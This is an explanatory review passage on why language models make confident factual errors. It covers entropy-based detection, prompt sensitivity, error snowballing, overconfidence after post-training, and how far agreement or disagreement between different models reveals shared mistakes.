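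When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods, the ones meant to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. But a confabulation may be a learned falsehood or a confident guess about something the model never learned. The standard for counting a model as having the right answer is also low. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma gave the right answer on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

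### A right answer lost to a change of wording

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set a stricter standard and then looked for confident errors on questions that met it. They used trivia and real Google queries, and open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

1. Ask each question after three solved examples, once taking the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. The model "knows" the answer if it consistently gives the right one.
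2. Ask again with a different introduction and one solved example. In the first version, a child wants help with a school project. In the second, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students prepare for a hard test. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and Bob, who only needs to pass, tries his best.
3. Keep the questions that the model now gets wrong, after discarding answers that might be synonyms or formatting faults. This removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.
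4. Measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy over repeated samples.

They then set a threshold between certain and uncertain answers, choosing the value that minimized the total of wrong answers above it and right answers below it in a sample with equal numbers of each. In the natural mix, right answers are far more common. With the child's introduction, for example, Mistral gave 18,916 right answers to trivia questions and 691 wrong ones. The best threshold for that mix would be lower, to avoid rejecting right answers, so more of the errors would count as certain.

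Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers to questions that the model had shown it could answer were above the threshold. For Mistral in the example above, this was about 20% of 691 errors, or roughly 140 errors on 19,600 known questions (0.7%).

Answers counted as "certain" also have lower probabilities in some models than in others. Mistral's threshold in this test was a probability of 0.5, and the published examples of certain errors by base models have first-token probabilities of 0.31 to 0.49. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were much more confident. About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

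In one published example, the tuned Llama was asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off and switched from "hydrogen chloride" to "hydrogen gas" with 98% probability, which is plainly wrong. But at least two of the six examples are defensible answers that the answer key marks as errors. One names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, and Parker did play her in the 2018 remake. Another gives "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in an area, which is the standard term.

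To check whether high-certainty errors were just noise, Simhi and colleagues measured how often the same questions triggered them under the two introductions. They divided the number of questions that did so under both introductions by the number that did so under at least one, and compared the result with 10,000 random draws of equally many errors. For the tuned Mistral on trivia, the overlap was 36%, against 8% by chance. The errors with the lowest certainty overlapped by 14%, so high-certainty errors seem to recur more. The difference was much smaller for base Mistral on Google queries, where the overlap was 35% for high-certainty errors, 29% for uncertain ones and 13% by chance. A faulty answer key would also produce some overlap, because a defensible answer would count as an error under both introductions.

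A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral. Changing the prompt led to errors on 3% to 14% of the questions that a model knew. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. When told to be truthful and meticulously accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. With the natural prompts, models were certain in 9% to 43% of such errors. For base Mistral, with certainty measured by first-token probability, these certain errors occurred on roughly 0.9% of the trivia questions it knew and 3.6% of the Google queries.

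*HACK* also tests whether a model has stored the right answers to questions it is said to know. If it has, changing its internal activations should sometimes make it give those answers. Simhi and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations as it answered. On trivia, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions that the model had never answered correctly. This gives some support to the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors of both kinds remained.

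### Text that follows an early mistake

A model that writes a long answer takes its own earlier words as given. Suppose it is writing about a little-known chemist and assigns probabilities of 40% to Lyon, 35% to Paris and 25% to Lille as the birthplace, an entropy of 1.56 bits. It writes "Lyon". Given that birthplace, it then assigns 95% to the University of Lyon as the place where the chemist studied, with an entropy of 0.29 bit. But the 95% applies only if the chemist was born in Lyon. If Lyon is right 40% of the time, and the university is right only when the city is, the university is right about 38% of the time. The model would be uncertain again if asked about the university in a new conversation.

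Researchers call it snowballing when one false claim leads a language model to make more. Chakrabarti measured this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to open questions, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was more likely to be false if the one before it was false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

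The paper's subtitle states that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models. This is true of the ratio between the error rate after a false claim and the error rate after a true one, but the largest model made fewer errors than the smallest in both cases. After a true claim, the next one was false 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the largest. The ratios imply that after a false claim, these rates were about 80% and 50%.

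A model could also make several false claims in a row because it knows little about the subject. Chakrabarti therefore adjusted the model's token probabilities as it wrote, using a stronger model for comparison. Wherever the two models' probabilities diverged sharply, the program reduced the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was unusual, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. This supports the view that what the model writes after its first mistake helps cause later false claims, although some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

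Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the false claims that directly followed a first false claim than on the first one. There were also almost four times as many of these later claims, so an entropy threshold set to catch the first would miss many of the rest. But this comparison includes only false claims, so it does not measure how well semantic entropy detects errors. If entropy also falls on true claims later in an answer, the later false claims could still have higher entropy than the true ones.

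### How post-training concentrates probability

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of answers. A further stage may reward answers that a program can verify.

A small calculation shows why rewards can remove signs of doubt. Suppose a model has narrowed a type of question down to two cities, and the first is right 60% of the time. Log loss is lowest if the model gives that city 60%. If training instead gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that names the first city with probability q earns on average

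0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model then names the first city every time. It is right more often than before, 60% of the time instead of 52%, but its entropy is zero and it is still wrong in 40% of cases.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, uses the loss −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) and m measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like cross-entropy, this loss keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that this drives the model towards unlimited confidence even on facts it never learned. The loss always favours a larger m, but this pressure weakens quickly as m grows. It also acts on training pairs, so its effect on new questions has to be measured.

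One study compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 trivia and general-knowledge questions. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and a confident error was a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Confident right answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. For Mistral-7B, the published counts give a share of 3.9% before tuning and 25% after. The paper's tables conflict on the counts and on whether the tuned models were more accurate, but a second set of figures also shows a rise for Mistral-7B, from 1.1% to 15%.

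The chat format explains part of the rise in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues gave tuned models a bare question without it, these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights are the main cause. But in their counts, removing the format left only about half of the rise for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B.

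TÜLU 3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B with every stage of its training public, shows the change step by step. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout. The middle columns give shares of all questions:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
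| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Post-training raised this model's confidence in both right and wrong answers, but by a larger proportion in wrong ones. Three tokens at 95% each give the whole answer a probability of only 86%, so some errors are expected, and the 13% alone does not prove overconfidence.

Post-training also seems to concentrate probability on wrong choices more strongly in larger models. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters at the point where they begin their answer. In one example, where the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral, the model gave 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", which all begin accepted names for it, and 31% to "Mos", which begins a different answer. The right answer had about half the probability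 in total, but the model wrote "Mos" because it was the most likely single token.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the possible first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 20%. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest tuned models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Four fifths of these failures are weak evidence that the model had the right answer. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" counts towards Smith even if the model favoured Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model did have the right answer.

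In the remaining fifth, the first token was already wrong. The average probability of that token rose with model size in tuned Qwen models, from 0.31 to 0.57, but stayed near 0.3 in base models. Even at an average of 0.57, most of these errors would not count as confident at the 95% level.

### Why resampling misses a stable wrong answer

Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to questions on which tuned models had made confident errors, using a moderate amount of randomness. About 68% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted, and the right answer appeared only 6% to 7% of the time. They then tested which signals could separate 500 right answers from 500 wrong ones when all of them had a confidence of at least 95%:

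| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

If a model assigns 97% probability to an answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 74% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Resampling therefore cannot expose an error that the model makes consistently.

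Ten samples are also too few to reveal small differences in probability. Suppose a model gave every wrong answer a probability of 97% and every right answer 99%. Those probabilities would separate right from wrong perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but agreement among ten samples would have an AUROC of only about 0.58. This may be why the final layer's entropy, which is calculated from the whole distribution over the next token, still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones when resampling was almost no help. Entropy was only slightly better than the answer's own probability.

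The near-chance figures for resampling need confirmation because they conflict with others in the same table. For Mistral-7B, the table also reports that resampling catches 95% of errors while wrongly flagging only 8% of right answers, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.87. Even if the low figures are right, they apply only to answers given with more than 95% confidence. Farquhar and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy covered answers at every level of confidence, including many for which it is easier to tell right from wrong.

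The remaining signal has limited practical value. Withholding the 20% of these confident answers with the highest final-layer entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Five remedies applied at answering time, including self-correction and majority votes, removed at most 8.3% of confident errors when required to keep 97% of the right answers. An instruction to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of the errors but lost more than a third of the right answers.

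A model's internal activations may reveal more about its errors than its output does. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of base and preference-trained versions of Mistral-7B. The classifiers separated confident right answers from confident errors with an AUROC of about 0.80. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues likewise found that such classifiers were better than certainty-based methods at catching confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew. Both kinds of classifier need labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

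### Do larger and closed models behave the same way?

Most of these results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Size alone did not remove the problem within the range tested. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion one, and the sharpening that Yeom and colleagues measured persisted in models with up to 72 billion parameters. They could not test closed models because their method needs the full distribution over first tokens. They cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and substantially less so after post-training.

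The tests of newer closed models described earlier measured stated confidence, and the results ranged from almost exact calibration to high confidence in many wrong answers. They do not show how concentrated those models' distributions are. Outsiders can at least measure how often a closed model gives the same wrong answer, because repeating a question needs no special access.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

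Post-training can also reduce confident errors if the reward depends on confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a probability p after its answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right, and it gets more reward if it is right more often.

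Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence for every answer would have had a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model did more than lower its confidence on all answers. Strongly overconfident errors fell from 88.6% of all errors to 3.9%. The paper gives two definitions of these errors, one based on a stated confidence above 0.7 and the other on a second model's reading of the reasoning, so the calibration figures are firmer evidence.

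Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one, and a wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and none with one. Under these rewards, adding a marker earns more points on average whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, and average accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Both experiments changed what the model writes about its confidence, but they do not show that its token entropy became a better guide to whether it is right.

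Another remedy changes preference training. Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on m in the DPO loss and set it lower where the original model was less certain. The original model made 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes through the training data, standard DPO produced 2,409 and the modified method 1,559, or 35% fewer. After a single pass, the modified method produced only 2.4% fewer than standard DPO. The ceiling therefore mostly prevented long training from adding confident errors and removed few of those already there.

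Kim and colleagues point out that as training makes models say "I don't know" more often, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. The error-detection methods they re-tested flagged "I don't know" answers more often than confident errors. A benchmark that counts "I don't know" as an error can therefore make a detector look better at catching confident errors than it is.

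## Do other models catch one model's confident errors?

Resampling rarely exposes an error that a language model makes consistently, but a model from another developer, with different training data and post-training, may give a different answer. Suppose one model names Lyon as a chemist's birthplace in all ten samples, and a second model names Lille in all ten. Each model's answers have a semantic entropy of zero, but at least one model must be wrong.

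### A score for disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a score that needs only the models' written answers. A program rates how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for identical meanings. The score has two parts:

- Self-inconsistency is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers.
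- Cross-model disagreement is the average similarity among the model's own answers, minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to other models' answers, its self-inconsistency is 0.05 and its cross-model disagreement is the difference between the two similarities, 0.55. The total is 0.60. The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out of the sum, so the total is 1 minus the similarity to the other models' answers. If the other models give the same answer, the disagreement is zero and the total is 0.05, whether or not that answer is right.

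The main tests used five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks that included trivia, arithmetic, translation and summaries. Both measures used ten answers per question. Self-inconsistency took all ten from one model, and the total took two from each of the five.

Hamidieh and colleagues looked for confident errors by pooling the tasks and selecting the 5% of cases in which a model's repeated answers were most consistent. Within this group, models disagreed with each other significantly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The difference shrank as models became less consistent, so other models were most informative where resampling a single model is least useful. Some earlier methods would have skipped these highly consistent cases because they consulted a second model only when the first was inconsistent.

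When answers at every level of consistency were included, the total score had a higher average AUROC than self-inconsistency on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.13 on translation from German, 0.14 on questions about a passage, and 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On a set of hard factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

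The gains from withholding answers were smaller. When the researchers withheld the most uncertain 20% of answers, the total score gave higher accuracy than self-inconsistency on eight of the ten tasks, with the largest improvement on HotpotQA (69.2% against 66.2%). When they withheld only 10%, the total score gave higher accuracy on four tasks, slightly lower on four and equal on two. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved on every task.

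The AUROC rose least on TruthfulQA, on arithmetic problems with written reasoning and on questions about scientific papers. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions that have several valid answers, or an answer that can be phrased in many ways, so models can differ without being wrong. TruthfulQA's questions also invite popular misconceptions, so the models may have given some of the same false answers.

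### What unanimity is worth

Suppose three models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. All three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the questions if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they fail on exactly the same questions.

An intermediate case needs a model of how errors cluster. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, assumes that some questions are harder than others for every model, and describes the difficulty with a beta distribution. For an error correlation of ρ, set k = 1/ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.5, k is 1, and the chance that all three models are wrong is

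(0.2 / 1) × (1.2 / 2) × (2.2 / 3) = 8.8%.

The last column of the table gives the share of one model's errors that both of the others repeat:

| Errors | All three right | All three wrong | Unanimous answers that are right | Errors that both others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 0.8% | 98.5% | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 67.2% | 8.8% | 88.4% | 44% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 80% | 100% |

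The odds that a single model's answer is right are 4 to 1. If three models all give the same answer, the odds rise to 64 to 1 when their errors are independent, but only to about 8 to 1 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If their errors are identical, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Disagreement between models is still informative when their errors are correlated. If both other models contradict the first, the probability that the first is wrong rises from 20% to 80% when errors are independent, and to 60% when their correlation is 0.5. But correlation also makes such disagreement rarer, because the models are more often wrong together.

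Models that are wrong about a yes-or-no question must all give the same answer, but when there are more possible answers, they can disagree. Liu therefore multiplies the chance that all the models are wrong by sᴹ, where M is the number of models and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. If s is one half, the 8.8% chance falls to 1.1%, and a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. The value of agreement thus depends on whether models fail on the same questions and whether they then give the same wrong answer.

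### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

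Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The agreement is still harmful, because a user who polls the models gets the same wrong answer from several of them.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the 71-model leaderboard, the fitted results imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer or architecture mattered slightly more than this difference in accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, and also found that mistakes became more similar as capability rose.

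Frontier models from 2026 still tend to make errors on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard each item was for a group of smaller models barely changed this correlation.

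A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes. A group of n models with an average error correlation of ρ carries as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. The three frontier judges are worth 1.4 by this measure, and ten judgments from smaller models with a correlation of 0.21 are worth 3.5. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the value can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of models is worth more than two independent ones. The formula measures how much the share of votes varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

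Shared training text is one likely reason that models make the same errors, but apparently not the only one. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet the answers of some pairs of models correlated at up to 0.35. Models therefore also share answering habits unrelated to knowledge of the question.

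In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from a forecasting site. The average correlation between their errors was very high, at 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two people independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. The human forecasters on the site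 had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

### Voting against the best single model

A majority vote of several models can do worse than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure overstates their agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

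At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answers but that voting cannot recover them. The 98.4% is weak support for this, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

The vote was still more accurate than the 15 models were on average (about 75%), so someone who did not know which model to trust would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The vote lost to the best model partly because most of the other models were much weaker.

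Numerical estimates allow a finer test, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unmeasured quantities, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured errors in powers of ten.

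For a typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors depended on which question was asked, so repeated answers to a question missed by a similar amount in the same direction. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by more than 70%. Errors in single answers were less correlated between different models (0.59) than within one model (0.91).

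Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of copies of each. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team made up only of copies of the most accurate model. The models had extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length before giving an estimate.

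Discussion between models can also create agreement without improving the answers. When copies of a model read one another's estimates and revised their own, the typical spread within a team of five fell by 93% over three rounds, but the error that came from the question changed by less than 1%. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between models that answered separately.

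Adding more models to a majority vote does not remove an error that most of them share. Suppose that on 10% of questions a misconception leads 80% of all possible models to the same wrong answer, and that on the rest most models are right. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes certain to be right on the 90% and wrong on the 10%. The theorem in *Odds Law* covers this case. It also shows that if more than half of the models are right on each question, a large enough vote gives the right answer even when their errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when errors are positively dependent, even a very large committee makes some errors. It fits its model to votes from 28 language models.

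### When agreement can be trusted

Liu had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 answer the same questions separately. Agreement was an excellent sign of correctness on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the four models agreed on 85% of the problems and 99.5% of their unanimous answers were right. Unanimous answers were right less often on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions (76.9%), and on the broader MMLU-Pro (70.2%).

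| Test | Accuracy of the most common answer | Accuracy when all four agree | All four give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On all three tests, answers were more likely to be right when the models agreed unanimously. But on MMLU-Pro, nearly a third of unanimous answers were wrong, and a stricter agreement threshold could not filter them out because the models already agreed completely.

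The difference arises mostly from how many wrong answers are possible. A mistake in a calculation can produce almost any number, so two models that go wrong seldom reach the same result, whereas a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro has to be one of a few listed options. Liu inspected the shared errors on GPQA and found that they came from conventions every model applied, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

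Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found shared errors in mathematics too. When several of their models answered a question from a similar mathematics collection incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On four sets of yes-or-no questions, where only one wrong answer is possible, none of the five voting methods they tried consistently beat a single answer, even with 125 votes per question.

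These results fit with those of Hamidieh and colleagues, who measured whether models disagree more on wrong answers than on right ones. That can be true even if models repeat one another's errors fairly often. In the three-model example with a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the other two models contradicts the first on 56% of its errors but only 16% of its right answers. Both repeat the remaining 44% of its errors. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of an error, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right if the models share training data or methods.

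### Which differences between models help

Models from different companies can still make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Liu found that origin mattered somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

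Models of different strength share fewer errors. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small judges were right only about 66% of the time. A rough calculation shows the trade-off for a frontier judge that is wrong on 8% of yes-or-no decisions:

| Second judge | Share of errors it contradicts | Share of all decisions it contradicts | First judge wrong when contradicted |
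|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: 66% right, independent errors | 66% | 37% | 14% |
| Frontier model: 92% right, error correlation 0.56 | 40% | 6.5% | 50% |

The small model contradicts more of the errors, but mostly because it contradicts so many decisions. The frontier model contradicts far fewer, and half of those are errors. A small model is therefore the better choice for a user who can check a third of all decisions, but a user who can check only a few should have a second frontier model.

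Anyone choosing a second model would like to know in advance whether it will fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to predict this from ordinary text that the models write, using file compression. If two texts share many patterns, a compressor needs little extra space to store both together. The distance between texts x and y is

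(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length. If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the pair to 110, the distance is 0.1. If the pair takes 190, it is 0.9. Tieman and Markou also compress versions with the bytes in random order, and remove the part of the distance that these versions explain, so that the rest reflects the order of the text and not merely which characters it contains.

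They computed this distance for all 703 pairs of 38 models from answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They also measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, beyond what chance and tempting wrong options would produce. Pairs with more distant texts shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The excess agreement on wrong answers was about half as large in the most distant group of pairs as in the closest group (0.086 against 0.167).

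A correlation of −0.216 is too weak to predict a particular pair's behaviour, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Similarity in meaning did not help by itself, with a correlation of −0.019 after adjusting for accuracy. Two models that phrase their ideas differently, or even express different ideas in open-ended writing, may still fail on the same exam questions. If labelled questions from the intended use exist, testing the models on them directly would be more informative.

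### Checking against an outside source

An outside source can reveal an error that every model shares. If several sorting machines all read a foreign 1 as a 7, a street directory can show that the address with a 7 does not exist. Similarly, a language model's output can be checked against a statute or a database, by running the code, or with a proof checker.

Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian study depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. Asking more models without access to these documents would not supply the missing facts.

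*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares two ways of checking a model's answer. One alters parts of the question and observes how the model's preference between answers changes. The other compares the answer with a reliable reference text. The reference check did better, with an AUROC of 0.987 on questions about scientists and 0.926 on a subset of facts that the model appeared to know. These figures apply when someone has already found the right reference text.

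Evidence for checking a model's answer is often hard to find. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), adding web search consistently improved models' ability to detect and correct false statements, generally by more than extra reasoning did. But search results could be incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models had trouble using them. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes such checks as precise when evidence is available and worse when coverage is poor, and says each search adds delay. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier test in which commercial legal research tools answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time, although they retrieved documents first. A web page may also repeat the misconception that the models learned, which makes it no more independent than another model.

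Looking up every answer takes a lot of work, so a system might look up only the answers on which models disagree. This would catch many errors that a single model makes consistently. It would miss every error the models share, unless the system also looked up a random sample of unanimous answers. That sample would at least show how often the models agree on a wrong answer.
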